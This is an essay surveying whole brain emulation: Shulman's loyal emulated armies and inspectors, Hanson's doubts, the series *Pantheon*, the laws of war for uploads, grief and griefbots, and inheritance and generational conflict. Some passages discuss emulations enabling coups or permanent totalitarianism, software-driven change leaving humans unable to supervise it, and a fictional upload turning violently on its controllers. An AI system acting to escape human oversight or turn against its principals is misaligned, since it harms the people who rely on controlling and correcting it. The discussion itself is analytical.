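In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) describes how a state could get more reliable soldiers than any army has had. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims.

The state would start with someone whose values already inclined her to accept deletion in its service. Shulman suggests that a soldier willing to die once for her country might be willing to do it a hundred million times, provided that other copies could continue her life's projects. The state would then test her copies exhaustively. It could offer one of them a bribe in a staged situation, watch her software as she decided, and try a larger bribe on the next copy. Once satisfied that she was loyal, it would save that version of her. The copies would agree beforehand to be deleted after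 a short period of work and replaced by fresh copies of the saved version, so their loyalties would have little time to change.

To illustrate the military consequences, he imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Ordinary people would find that terrible. He argues that for a superorganism, losing 90% of its members would be no worse than the daily routine of deletion and replacement, since it could build new hardware with the spoils of war.

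The example is less alarming for a country whose citizens are still human. An emulated army might be happy to risk retaliation, but the humans whom retaliation would kill have no backups. The example fits a state populated and governed by emulated minds. Even there, the spoils might be small, because the attacker would have destroyed the country it meant to plunder. Deterrence could still work if the other side threatened something the superorganism valued, such as its chip factories and the vaults holding its saved scans. But threats to kill people would deter such a state much less.

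Shulman expects competition to spread these methods. A country could ban short-lived copies, but if economies of emulated workers doubled every few weeks, a country without a ban might soon be strong enough to disarm everyone else. Others might drop their bans to avoid this. Shulman (2011) similarly argues that the prospect of overwhelming military advantage works against any wish to slow down advanced AI. Human diplomats might also be too slow to help. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, discusses the concern that change driven by human-level software, including emulations, could leave biological humans without time to deliberate or supervise.

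Shulman also sees a way for copies to prevent a race. Countries often refuse inspections because inspectors can spy. He proposes that joint teams of copies from each country inspect both countries. Their messages would be short and public, to stop them from passing codes. The teams would regularly return to their saved states, so no inspector could take a military secret home. This is ingenious, but each country would have to trust the computers on which the inspectors ran, which again raises Eckersley and Sandberg's question about security.

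The loyal copies Shulman describes would remove an important obstacle to coups, although he does not discuss coups by name. Plotters usually can't be sure what their troops will do. In August 1991, an attempt by Soviet hardliners to seize power collapsed after commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Someone who commanded copies of a single tested soldier would know in advance how they would act. Shulman imagines saved minds staffing the police as well, perhaps with one copy for every other resident, and writes that such police could enforce a liberal constitution or an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism". The outcome would depend on who chose the soldier. A legislature could choose someone who had refused every illegal order in testing, but it would also have to stop a general from secretly replacing her file with another.

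### Hanson's doubts about loyalty on a large scale

Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, accepts that shared values help people coordinate, especially in war, but doubts that such values would unite a whole country. Both evolution and human organisations have produced strong loyalty in small groups and much less in large ones, so he expects a team or a firm to share values more closely than a nation does. Parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, and finding and removing every resulting difference in values could take a lot of resources.

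Relying on one saved mind also limits an army's expertise. A pilot, a mechanic and an intelligence analyst each learn things on the job, and nobody may know how to merge what they have learned into one person. If the army keeps returning to a single version, it gets somebody who is adequate at all three jobs but worse at each than a specialist. Hanson also suspects that making minds even more loyal than humans already are would weaken them in some other way, perhaps by reducing their mental agility.

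In Shulman's account, emulations cooperate because they share aims, but Hanson expects property, contracts and trade to provide most of the same benefits. A person could agree, before being copied, that each copy would end when its money ran out. Copies would need enforceable property rights anyway, to stop copies of other people from robbing or enslaving them. Hanson expects that workers in the same trade would often be copies of one highly trained person, and that this would help them coordinate a little better. In an army, this might mean a regiment made up of copies of one woman, serving beside regiments of copies of other people under an ordinary government.

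If Hanson is right, we are unlikely to see a country willing to lose 90% of its population. His objections are much weaker for coups, which can succeed with a few loyal units in the capital. A palace guard is a small group doing one job, so the drawbacks he describes would hardly apply. But if every soldier in a regiment were a copy of the same person, an enemy who stole one scan and found a lie that worked on her could use it on the whole regiment.

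### Companies and governments in *Pantheon*

Craig Silverstein's animated series *Pantheon* (2022), based on short stories by Ken Liu, is the fullest fictional treatment of an arms race in uploads, which it calls uploaded intelligences (UIs). The technology company Logorhythms scans an employee, David Kim, as he is dying, tells his family that the procedure failed, and secretly puts his upload to work. In India, the head of a telecoms company has an engineer, Vinod Chanda, scanned against his will. The scan kills him, and the company puts his upload to work too.

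Rival governments learn the companies' secret, acquire UIs and use them against one another's computer systems, and the conflict threatens to become a new kind of world war. UIs can think far faster than the officials who deploy them, but a flaw makes them deteriorate as they use their powers. Logorhythms is desperate to repair the flaw. Its late founder, Stephen Holstrom, had arranged for the company to raise a clone of him, Caspian, partly in the hope that the boy would grow up clever enough to find a fix.

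The series combines the conditions that Eckersley and Sandberg consider most dangerous. The technology arrives in secret, computers are already fast enough to make UIs formidable, and a skilled attacker can get into almost anything. These conditions make the escalation believable, and it closely matches Eckersley's fear of groups that attack first because they are afraid of each other. But if defenders could secure their networks, most of the story's attacks would fail.

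*Pantheon* differs most from Shulman's scenario on loyalty. Its uploaded minds are mainly individuals with grievances, and Chanda turns violently against the people who used him. His reaction seems realistic for someone who was killed and then given access to the world's computers. The state in Shulman's scenario would avoid this by choosing a volunteer and testing her first, which makes the scenario less dramatic but probably more dangerous.

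### Combatant, conscript or weapon

The law of armed conflict, the treaties and customs that limit how states may fight, has no category for an emulated soldier. It broadly divides what armies use into people, who have rights, and things such as weapons, which have none. Members of a state's armed forces are combatants, whom the enemy may attack but may not punish merely for having fought. Conscripts have the same rights as volunteers.

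Today, Joan would probably count as a thing, because the treaties protect persons and no state recognises her as one. Her government could try to change this by enlisting her, since states largely decide who belongs to their forces. The enemy could reply that giving a missile's guidance computer a rank does not make it a soldier. Her own side might also be inconsistent, insisting she was a person if the enemy captured her but treating her as software when it wanted to delete her.

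The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires its member states to check whether any new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. The United States never joined, but it reviews new weapons as a matter of policy. If Joan were part of a weapon, government lawyers would ask whether she could reliably tell soldiers from civilians. She would keep learning after the review, so the safest way to keep the weapon as approved would be to restore her from a backup every few weeks, erasing her memories since the review. If she were a combatant instead, the army would train her without reviewing her, and a court could try her for war crimes if it could find the copy who had committed them. Lawyers might still have to review the practice of restoring soldiers from backup, since that is arguably a method of warfare.

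Whether the law classifies uploads as people or things also affects what an attacker may bomb. A data centre that runs military planners is a lawful target, but an attacker must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. If uploads are people, the deaths of a million civilian uploads in the same building would normally make the attack unlawful, whereas if they are things, the attacker would have to weigh only the damage to property.

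The Protocol forbids attacks on a person who clearly shows that she intends to surrender and stops fighting. A human soldier can put down her rifle and raise her hands. Joan, flying a drone from a data centre in her own country, can send a message and land the aircraft. But the enemy can't easily tell whether the message is a trick, and thirty-nine other copies of her may still be fighting. Her commanders could also restore her to her state before she surrendered. An emulated soldier in a robot body could surrender more convincingly, because the enemy could seize the body with the computer inside it.

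Joan would have much more protection after capture if she counted as a person. Under the Third Geneva Convention (1949), a prisoner of war has to give only her name, rank, date of birth and serial number. Captors may not torture or coerce her, experiment on her, or force her to serve in their forces. Those rules would prohibit much of what an interrogator could do to Joan's copies, such as leaving one alone for six subjective months. They do not clearly prohibit lying to her, so the staged rescue might be lawful, even if the interrogator tried it five hundred times. The drafters had no reason to consider whether a captor may copy a prisoner.

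Captors must also send prisoners home without delay when the fighting ends. A captor could return Joan's file and keep five hundred copies without breaking the treaty as written. Her government could demand that the captor delete them all, but if the copies are persons, it would be asking the captor to kill prisoners of war. The captor would instead have to send every copy home, and her government would need somewhere to run them all.

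## How would people grieve for someone who has been uploaded?

In *Pantheon*, David Kim's wife and his daughter, Maddie, believe his employer's lie that the upload failed, and they mourn him for two years. Then Maddie starts getting messages, written only in emoji, from a stranger who turns out to be her father. He takes her side against the girls who bully her at school.

The plot comes from Ken Liu's short story "The Gods Will Not Be Chained", which Big Think republished in 2025. In the story, the father's employer wanted to copy his skill at seeing patterns. The series adds a commercial reason for his return, as its creator explains in Big Think's *"Pantheon" creator Craig Silverstein on uploading our brains to the internet*. The companies at first run only the analytical parts of their uploads' brains and regularly wipe their memories, then discover that uploads do better work with the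 emotional parts restored. Once David's emotions are restored, he goes looking for his family.

### Maddie and Ellen

Gizmodo's *Pantheon Weaves a Sci-Fi Mystery About Grief and Morally Slippery Technology* describes how Maddie isn't ready to let go of her father, David, while her mother, Ellen, has done her best to move on. Ellen asks the company to destroy David's data. It refuses, and Maddie shuts down its computer systems until it hands him over. Ellen, who has a new partner named Gabe, won't speak to David for a while. When they do talk, they agree to stay close friends but not to resume the marriage. Gizmodo singles out a scene in which they make peace as avatars in a fantasy game.

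Maddie acts on the optimistic view of survival, that a person continues wherever his memories and character do. Ellen's request to destroy the data makes sense if she holds the pessimistic view or thinks David would rather be dead than owned. Big Think writes that the family "quickly get over" his lack of a body, which is true of Maddie but not of her mother. Ellen eventually seems to accept that he is David, but she still doesn't want him as a husband. A teenager can get much of what she needs from a father over the phone, but a marriage is harder to maintain that way, so even a family that agreed about survival might disagree about what it had lost.

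### What grief responds to

In *Grief* (2021), the philosopher Michael Cholbi argues that we grieve for people in whom we have invested our practical identities, meaning our sense of who we are and how we should live. A wife plans her evenings, her money and her old age around her husband. When he dies, their relationship can't go on as it was, and grief is the emotional work of taking in that change and deciding how to live now. This explains why people grieve for a difficult father but barely notice the death of a kind stranger.

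One complaint about Cholbi's account is that it makes grief too much about the survivor. Ellen is presumably also sad for David's sake, because he lost the rest of his life. In an ordinary death the two losses come together, so it is hard to tell how much she grieves for each. Uploading could separate them. If David survives as an upload, he still has a future, but Ellen has lost the man who ate breakfast with her. On Cholbi's account, that loss gives her a reason to grieve.

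The family therapist Pauline Boss studied people who can't tell whether they have lost someone. She began in the 1970s with the families of American pilots missing in the Vietnam War, and called their situation "ambiguous loss". *Non-death loss and GenAI* (Manevich and Haber, 2026) describes two forms of it. A missing or kidnapped person is physically absent but present in the minds of the family, while a person with dementia is physically present but psychologically absent. In the second form especially, the loss has no clear end and no funeral to mark it, and other people may not recognise the family's grief. Boss advised families not to force a conclusion, because she thought they coped better if they could say that the person was probably gone but might not be.

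An upload doesn't quite fit either form. The missing pilot's wife doesn't know whether he is dead, but a search party could one day settle the question by finding his remains. Ellen already knows what happened to David's body and can ask the upload anything she likes, yet she may still not know whether her husband is dead, and she has no similar discovery to wait for.

### If the upload is the person

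Suppose that Martin Szabo's upload really is Martin, and that it starts running a week after the scan. His wife has lost his touch and his company at dinner, and she might grieve for these much as people do when an accident leaves a partner paralysed. But she has no reason to give him up, and mourning him as dead would be a mistake.

Grieving is harder if the uploaded person comes back years later. Ellen had two years to learn to live without David, and had largely succeeded. If grief is partly deciding how to live now, his return undid that decision. It would be more painful if the upload had been paused, because he would feel he had kissed his wife goodbye yesterday and would find her living with somebody else. He would have every reason to be heartbroken, even though she had done nothing wrong.

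### If the upload is a copy

Suppose that the upload is a new person with Martin's memories. Martin is dead, and his widow should grieve for him as other widows do, even though the upload talks to her in Martin's voice. The upload is bereaved too, because he remembers the whole marriage and the woman he remembers marrying thinks of him as a stranger. For her, getting to know him might be a little like becoming close to a dead husband's twin brother, except that a twin wouldn't have her husband's memories.

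If Joan's daughter spent an hour a week with each of the forty copies of her mother, the visits would take as much time as a full-time job. It is hard to say how much she should grieve if the agency deleted one of them, because she would lose someone who loved her as a daughter but still have thirty-nine others who could comfort her.

If scanning ever becomes harmless, a family could have the upload and the source at the same time. Manevich and Haber discuss a hypothetical chatbot that would imitate someone with dementia as he was before the illness. They worry that relatives might prefer it to the living man, who still needs their company. An upload from a scan made at sixty, before he fell ill, would be far more tempting, since the upload would actually remember his wife after the man himself had forgotten her. She would then experience both of Boss's forms of ambiguous loss at once, with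 one husband absent in mind and another absent in body.

Most families would not know which of these cases they were in, because philosophers are fairly evenly divided on whether copying preserves a person. Relatives could also disagree. Joan's daughter might hold a funeral, and Joan's brother might refuse to come because he had spoken to Joan that morning. Boss's advice seems right up to a point, since Martin's widow doesn't have to settle the nature of personal identity before she takes a call from the upload. But she does have to decide whether she is free to marry again and whether to spend her savings on his hosting, and accepting that he may be Martin doesn't settle either question.

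### If the owner controls the visits

Suppose the translation agency allows Joan's daughter twenty minutes with one copy of her mother every Sunday. This resembles visiting a prisoner, except that Joan may not remember last Sunday if the agency has since restored her from a backup. If she is cold and distracted one week, she might be tired or angry, or the agency might have edited her or put a different copy on the line. Her daughter has no way to find out, and Joan may not know either.

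The families Boss studied were uncertain because of a war or an illness. Here, the agency causes much of the uncertainty and could end it by giving the daughter an honest record of what it had done to her mother. This loss is crueller in one way, because somebody is choosing to inflict it, but it is also easier to prevent than the loss caused by dementia. If the agency tells the truth, the older doubt about whether the upload is Joan will remain.

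### Imitation and emulation in "Be Right Back"

Nobody has grieved for a real upload. The nearest thing is a griefbot, a chatbot that imitates a dead person from their messages, recordings or relatives' descriptions. "Be Right Back", a 2013 episode of *Black Mirror*, shows how far a griefbot is from an emulation. After Martha's partner, Ash, dies in a car crash, she pays a company to build a chatbot from what he wrote online. She later adds his voice, then a synthetic body. The copy is polite and obliging, which Ash often wasn't. Near the end, she takes it to a cliff and tells it to jump, and it gets ready to obey. When she says Ash would have been crying, it starts to cry and beg for its life.

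The griefbot begs because of how Martha described Ash. An emulation of Ash would have been afraid, or at least acted afraid, before she said anything, because it would be running a model of the brain that produced his fear. It could also surprise her with something true. It might remember what Ash was thinking about in the van that morning, which a griefbot could only make up because he never wrote it down.

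The difference matters when the dead appear to speak for themselves. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) discusses Christopher Pelkey, a murder victim whose AI-generated avatar addressed an Arizona court in 2025. His sister wrote the speech, in which he forgave his killer. She knew him well and may have guessed right, but an emulated Pelkey would have written his own speech and might not have forgiven the killer.

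### What griefbot users report

*Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which sixteen people aged 22 to 50 each talked to two simulated versions of someone they had lost, most often a grandparent. One version spoke as the dead person, and the other described that person as a family archivist would. Each conversation lasted about twenty minutes. The imitations were crude. Participants supplied a short description of the person's character and way of talking, and a researcher pasted their messages into GPT-4, by then an old model, and lightly edited the replies, which each took a minute or more to arrive.

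Even so, one man said that it "felt like I was actually talking with my grandpa". Participants often called the archivist "Grandma" or "Grandpa" too, even though it had just explained that it wasn't their grandparent. They cared more about tone than facts. For one man, a single greeting his stepfather would never have used ruined the conversation, although the chatbot had the stepfather's background right. Many participants found the first-person version more comforting. Some worried about coming to rely on it, but they more often worried that other, more vulnerable people would.

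Longer use seems to change what people remember. Li and Lan (2026), in *Remember You*, interviewed 26 people in China who had talked to a griefbot for one month to two years. Most said it comforted them. One woman felt guilty for having thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead, and feeling forgiven helped her, though she knew the forgiveness wasn't real. Another showed her griefbot an old photo, and it replied with a story about a windy day and a shared scarf. Afterwards, she couldn't tell whether she had forgotten that day or the chatbot had invented it.

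The evidence on whether griefbots help people recover is thin. Anna Xygkou and her colleagues interviewed ten mourners who had used chatbots (Undark, 2024). Most had used one to get through the worst of their grief and stopped within a year, though some had treated it as a listener or a friend and not as the dead person. A guest on Scientific American's *How AI Is Transforming the Grieving Process* agreed with the host that recently bereaved users seemed to become more sociable. Manevich and Haber, however, cite a study in which people who wanted a digital bond with the dead had worse symptoms of prolonged grief about five months later. But that study measured the wish for a bond, which is probably stronger in people whose grief is already severe. *Digital grief technology to support bereavement*, a systematic review of 30 articles, found reductions in grief and depression, but it covers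 online therapy and support groups as well as chatbots.

These are small groups of people who were willing to try a griefbot, and the interview studies had no comparison group. Li and Lan recruited participants on social media where people discuss digital mourning, which they acknowledge may explain why the participants were so positive.

The reassuring results don't transfer well to uploads. The mourners in Xygkou's study knew that they were talking to a chatbot, so they could stop when they felt better. If Martin's widow did the same, and her husband is a conscious person who loves her, closing his account would mean abandoning him. Daily conversations, which may be a sign of unhealthy dependence on a griefbot, are also normal between a wife and her husband.

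The findings on how easily people feel they recognize someone probably apply to uploads too. If a paragraph of description and an old chatbot can make a man feel that he is talking to his grandfather, then Maddie's certainty about the emoji messages is weak evidence that they came from her father. Families would be poor judges of whether an upload was accurate, and even worse judges of whether it was conscious. They would also find it hard to treat an upload as a mere program, even if the company and the law both treated it as one.

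### Paying to see the dead

In a 2018 article, Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi compared the data of the dead to human remains in a museum. They argued that the companies that make money from this data, which they call the digital afterlife industry, should treat it with similar dignity instead of using it only for profit. This is a good standard for a griefbot but too weak for an upload, because if Martin is conscious, mistreating him hurts him as well as offending the living.

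In *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024), the Cambridge researchers Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska imagine three services that might go wrong. In the first, a woman talks to a free griefbot of her grandmother, which starts recommending a food delivery company in her grandmother's voice when the premium trial ends. In the second, a dying mother leaves a griefbot for her eight-year-old son, and it confuses him by suggesting that they will soon meet. In the third, an old man secretly pays for twenty years of a griefbot of himself. One of his children ignores it, but it keeps sending messages. The other talks to it until she is exhausted, but can't suspend it because the contract was in her father's name.

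The researchers recommend giving relatives a way to opt out and retiring griefbots in a dignified way, perhaps with a ceremony. Opting out would also help the relatives of an upload, though it would hurt an uploaded father who really was lonely and waiting for an answer. Retirement doesn't work for uploads, because retiring one who wants to go on living would be an execution.

Ownership would also change what relatives pay. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* mentions Joshua Barbeau, who used a service called Project December to imitate his dead fiancée. The service sold conversation by the credit, and a chatbot ended when its credits ran out. A customer who can't afford more credits loses a comfort. Suppose Martin costs $10,000 a year to run, and when his prepaid hosting runs out the company asks his widow for $25,000. She can't switch providers because no other company has him, and if she refuses,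 he might stop running. Prisoners' families already face this kind of pricing. In 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission said a fifteen-minute call from a small jail cost up to $12.10.

An upload's owner could use contact with family to make the upload work. Threatening Joan with pain may be a poor way to get a good translation, but the agency could promise her the Sunday call with her daughter if she finishes a manual by Saturday. It could also tell her daughter that the calls will end if she talks to a journalist. Both would find it hard to refuse, because each would want to keep talking to the other. A griefbot's owner could put this pressure only on the family, since nothing can be taken from the dead person.

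Some relatives would want the owner to edit the person they had lost. One of the women Li and Lan interviewed corrected her griefbot when it didn't sound like her father, telling it, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." She also said she would gradually forget his stubborn, stern side because she didn't want him to be like that. Forgetting a dead person's faults is an ordinary kindness, and the main danger of doing it with a griefbot is that it could distort her memory of him. With an upload, the same request would mean altering a living mind to suit a customer. If engineers learn to do this reliably, a company could sell relatives a gentler version of their father as an upgrade, and he might never find out what it had removed.

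The company might also find it cheaper to replace Martin with a chatbot trained on his conversations with his widow. Running his copy costs thousands of dollars a year, while the chatbot would cost very little. The company could pause Martin, let the chatbot answer her messages, and keep charging her for hosting. Judging by the people in Manning's experiment, she might not notice for a long time.

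### Second deaths

When the companion app Soulmate closed in September 2023, some users described losing their chatbots as a death, although the characters had never been alive. Martin's widow would have a much stronger claim to call the loss of his upload a death. His first death came in hospital after months of illness, and people brought her food. She might learn of the second from a bankruptcy trustee's email giving thirty days' notice. Her employer would offer no leave, because he had legally died the year before. Li and Lan found that even ordinary mourners turned to griefbots partly because their friends had told them to move on.

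If the upload were deleted, this second death might also be harder to recover from. *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* cites research in which about 9.8% of people developed prolonged grief disorder after a natural death, compared with 49% after an unnatural one, such as an accident or a murder. The disorder is a persistent and disabling yearning for the dead. Nobody knows which kind of death a deletion would resemble, but it would be sudden, somebody would have decided on it, and the widow might believe she could have prevented it with more money.

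Manevich and Haber propose that companies simulating living people should be required to plan for the end of the service, and that the person simulated or a legal guardian should own the data. Both rules would suit uploads. A company that was shutting down could then transfer Martin to another host instead of deleting him, as a failing hospital transfers its patients, though someone would still have to pay for the hosting.

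Even deletion might not be final for his widow, because the scan would survive and the trustee could sell it. In *Pantheon*, David dies a second time when he uses up the last of his energy sending a video by another upload, Laurie Lowell, around the world. Maddie then learns that the company has kept a copy of him. She goes to Norway to delete it, but lets it run because she wants to see him, and the company deletes him once he has served its purpose. Before she died, Laurie asked her husband not to recover her code from the company's files. He can respect her wish, but he doesn't own the files, so he can't be sure that nobody else will start her again.

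## Why might uploading set generations against each other?

Martin's widow and Joan's daughter each have one uploaded relative to think about. If half a country uploaded, everyone else would also have to live with what the uploaded half left behind, and old and young would often want different things. Most of the thinking about this is in fiction, although philosophers have long argued about whether the old should make room for the young.

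### Leaving and staying

Ken Liu's short story *Staying Behind* (2020, first published in 2011) is set in Lowell, Massachusetts, decades after a company began uploading people to a data centre in Svalbard. The scan destroys the brain. The old and the terminally ill went first, and millions followed as the price fell. The narrator belongs to a small community that refused, whose high school has twelve students. He scavenges in ruined cities for parts to keep the generator running. He calls the uploaded "the dead" and searches his daughter Lucy's computer for messages from them.

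The narrator got his views from his mother, who believed that death gives life its meaning and made her family promise not to upload her. His father had her scanned anyway as she was dying. He had argued that she could still choose deletion if she disliked life as an upload, but would have no choice once she was dead. Soon afterwards the family received an email in her name, saying that she had been wrong and was ecstatic most of the time. The narrator didn't believe his mother had written it, and he couldn't check whether she had changed her views herself or the company had altered her mind.

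On the night of the school prom, Lucy goes to a clearing in the woods, where her uploaded aunt is waiting with a shuttle. Lucy's mother, Carol, helped her plan this. Carol will stay with her husband until they die, but she asks him what Lucy is supposed to do when the last bottle of aspirin is gone. He follows Lucy and points a gun at her. She tells him the choice is hers, not his, which is almost exactly what he screamed at his father on the night the shuttle took his mother. By morning she seems to have gone, though Liu doesn't describe her leaving.

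The narrator values the physical world, mortality, and children who carry on an old way of life. Carol wants her daughter to have a chance at something new. The repeated line counts against both men, the father who uploaded an unwilling woman and the son who tried to stop a willing girl. An essay in the science fiction magazine Strange Horizons points out that the narrator praises people who choose to stay but never considers that Lucy might be able to choose. The criticism is fair, but the narrator thinks the scan will kill her, and most parents who thought so would try to stop it. Liu has some sympathy with that fear. In an interview with Bleeding Cool about *Pantheon*, he said that the upload would not seem to be a continuation of you, at least from the perspective of the you who dies.

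Even if everyone chose freely, each departure would make staying harder. The narrator's town loses doctors, radio links and possible husbands and wives for its children. Something similar happened on St Kilda, a remote group of Scottish islands. Young people emigrated voluntarily, which left the old little choice but to leave too. The 36 remaining residents asked the government to move them to the mainland, which it did in 1930.

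Liu calls "Staying Behind" a prequel to his story *Altogether Elsewhere, Vast Herds of Reindeer*, in which the parent leaves and the child wants her to stay. The child, Renée, has never had a body and lives in the data centre. Eight parents each contributed part of their minds to make her. One of them, her mother Sophia, lived in the flesh for twenty-six years before uploading. Sophia has permission to launch a probe to a planet orbiting Gliese 581. The probe will take twenty-five years to get there, and its signal will take another twenty to come back. A transmitter will then send Sophia's mind to a robot on the planet. She can never return, and she will die when the robot eventually breaks down.

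Renée expects to live forever, and forty-five more years with her mother seem like nothing to her. Her father designs worlds with more dimensions than she can picture, so she can't see the appeal of one three-dimensional planet. Sophia thinks imagined worlds are beautiful but unreal, and that people have grown complacent inside them. According to Strange Horizons, the stories leave open whether mortality or immortality is more human. Liu gives Sophia the more eloquent argument, but he tells the story through the daughter she is leaving.

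### Fortunes that nobody inherits

The narrator of "Staying Behind" also believes that people die to make room for their children. A rich upload might not make room for anyone. Under today's law, a dead man's property goes to his heirs even if his upload is running, but he could arrange his affairs to avoid this.

In Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), which calls uploads "Copies", Thomas Riemann set up a foundation before he died to own his hardware and manage his estate. It pays its most senior lawyers almost a million a year and lobbies for Copies' rights. In 2050 Copies still have no human rights, but most control nearly all the wealth they had when they were alive. Poorer Copies depend on a global exchange that sells computing power to the highest bidder. Even the richest run seventeen times slower than a human, and the poor run slower still. Egan writes that 98% of Copies are of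 people who were very old or terminally ill. In *Attempting Immortality* (2000), the critic Ross Farnell calls the group they come from an "elite digital gerontocracy" (a gerontocracy is rule by the old).

A visitor, Paul Durham, warns Thomas of a backlash against Copies. He says most people hold a "Death Ethic", a belief that dying is the responsible thing to do. In his view, they tolerate a few immortal tycoons as a freak show but would not tolerate ten times as many. He predicts that governments will ban Copies and confiscate their foundations within about forty years. Durham has a reason to exaggerate, because he wants Thomas to pay him two million ecus for a way to survive the backlash.

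Thomas replies that scanning will one day be as cheap as a vaccine, and then everyone can join. He adds that Copies have stopped competing for hospital beds and use fewer natural resources than they did in life. Durham answers that the computers running Copies could save tens of thousands of lives by helping to steer typhoons. In the novel, a weather project has just bought all the computing power on the exchange for this purpose. Thomas's defence is good if computing is plentiful, but when it is scarce, every rich Copy is using computing power that living people need.

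Running slowly also helps a fortune grow. If Thomas's foundation had $10 million and earned 3% a year after inflation and running costs, it would have about $192 million after a century. He would have experienced less than six years, while his grandchildren would have died. He can also outwait his opponents: he expects European citizenship within ten years, which will feel to him like about seven months.

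English and American law used to limit how long the dead could control their money. Under the rule against perpetuities, a private trust generally had to pass its property to somebody within 21 years of the death of a person who was alive when the trust began. South Dakota abolished the rule in 1983, and many other states have since weakened or dropped it. A trust that paid an upload's bills could therefore last for centuries in some places. Unless the upload were a legal person, it could not be a beneficiary, and lawyers would have to describe the trust as one for a purpose.

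### Whether the old should make way

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that abolishing death would require abolishing births too. He thought we would then lose the newcomers who see the world for the first time, and that no amount of accumulated experience could replace them.

Uploads take up less room than people with bodies, so they could have some children. Suppose that a million people never die and that each couple in every generation has one child. The million have 500,000 children and 250,000 grandchildren, and the total never reaches two million, however long this continues. This avoids crowding, but the first generation always remains more than half the population and can outvote all its descendants combined. If each couple has two children instead, the first generation soon loses its majority, but the population and its computing bill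 grow without limit.

There is some evidence that powerful people hold newcomers back. The economist Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues (2019) studied research fields after the premature deaths of 452 eminent life scientists. Scientists who had never worked with the deceased published 8% more in the field on average, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. This supports Jonas's worry, although the newcomers might have done just as well if the eminent scientists had retired.

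Defenders of long life build on that last possibility. The philosopher John Harris argued in 2000 that extending a life is the same kind of act as saving one. He called a policy of ensuring that people die after a fair span of years "generational cleansing" and thought it would be very hard to justify. If professors stay in their jobs too long, a university can make them retire. A government can limit terms of office and tax large fortunes every thirty years instead of waiting for the owner to die. In *New Methuselahs* (2018), the philosopher John Davis proposes that people who extend their lives should have to limit how many children they have.

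Harris seems right that making room for a younger colleague is a poor reason to let someone die. But Davis's rule would lead to the permanent majority in the example above, and the voters needed to pass term limits and taxes would be the ones who lost by them. Until now the old have lost power whether or not they agreed. A country that expected many uploads would therefore do better to pass such limits early, while most voters still expected to benefit.

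### Scanning a child

Hanson expects destructive scans of "the most promising young children" soon after the first adult volunteers. Employers would have a motive to scan children, since a child could grow up learning the skills of the new economy and work longer before her mind became inflexible. Hanson replied to Caplan that the first people scanned would be volunteers, but an eight-year-old can't volunteer. Her parents would sign for her, and Hanson notes that in hard times some parents sold their children into slavery rather than let them starve.

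Suppose Ines is a healthy eight-year-old, and a company offers her parents $2 million to scan her because she is exceptionally good at mathematics. If scanning kills, as some philosophers think, her parents would be ending her life and selling a different person who has her memories. Courts don't let parents take that kind of risk for a child who doesn't need treatment. In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), a case about a nine-year-old who sold religious magazines with her guardian, the US Supreme Court said that parents may become martyrs themselves but may not "make martyrs of their children".

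The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued more generally in 1980 that children have a right to an open future, and that adults therefore should not take away choices a child will be entitled to make when she grows up. Scanning Ines now would prevent her from ever choosing to keep her body, while waiting would still let her choose to be scanned at eighteen.

Her parents might reply that waiting would ruin her chances. Hanson expects an economy of emulated workers to double in size every month or so, and in ten years there might be nothing left for a newcomer to do. But every other human child would have the same problem, and giving them all an income would be a much better solution than scanning the cleverest.

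The case for scanning is far stronger if Ines has a week to live and doctors can do nothing more. She would lose at most a week, and the scan might save her life. Belgium already accepts an earlier death for some dying children. Since 2014, it has let doctors end the life of a terminally ill child who is in unbearable pain, understands what she is asking for, and has her parents' agreement. A law allowing Ines's scan could also forbid anyone to sell or copy her, and require enough money to be set aside to run her until she is grown. A perfect model of her brain as it is now might stay eight years old for ever, so engineers would have to know how to make an emulated brain mature.

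The safeguard that works best for adults, a right to stop, is hard to give to a child. The Copies in *Permutation City* have a "bale-out" option that shuts them down, and 15% of those made from old or dying people use it, usually within hours of waking. The figure is fictional, but some real uploads might well find their existence unbearable. We would not normally let an eight-year-old decide to die. If Ines woke up terrified and begged her parents to switch her off, they would have to judge whether she would feel better in a month, and nobody could tell them from experience.

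Scanning dying children would also be good publicity. Durham says that promoters in his world resurrect a few carefully chosen terminally ill children every year to make the public like Copies. The children may benefit, but a company choosing them for publicity would favour those who looked good on television.

Teenagers like Lucy are harder to classify. Since the *Gillick* ruling in 1985, English law has let children under sixteen consent to medical treatment if they understand it well enough, but judges have overruled teenagers who refused life-saving treatment. A judge who regarded uploading as treatment might let Lucy upload, while one who regarded it as suicide would stop her, however mature she was.

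### Parents and children at different speeds

Suppose a mother uploads at forty, when her son is ten, and he keeps his body. Her subjective age is forty plus her speed multiplied by the calendar years since the scan. The table compares their ages if she runs at ten times normal speed or at one-seventeenth of normal speed, which Egan's rich Copies can manage.

| Calendar years since the scan | Son's age | Mother's age at ten times normal speed | Mother's age at a seventeenth of normal speed |
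|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 50 | 40.1 |
| 10 | 20 | 140 | 40.6 |
| 32 | 42 | 360 | 41.9 |
| 75 | 85 | 790 | 44.4 |

The fast mother lives through a century between her son's tenth and twentieth birthdays, and may remember little of what he was like at ten. After thirty-two years, the slow mother is younger than her son. If he calls for an hour every week, the calls come about every ten hours for her, and each feels three and a half minutes long.

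Sophia works on overclocked hardware in Antarctica, so she runs faster than her daughter Renée. When she visits after a year away, she tells Renée that Renée has changed less than she expected. They synchronise their clocks when they embrace. Strange Horizons describes a farewell trip to the ruins of Manhattan, where they slow down together and watch forty-five years go by. The poorer Copies in *Permutation City* similarly meet in "slow clubs", where everyone runs at the pace of the slowest person present.

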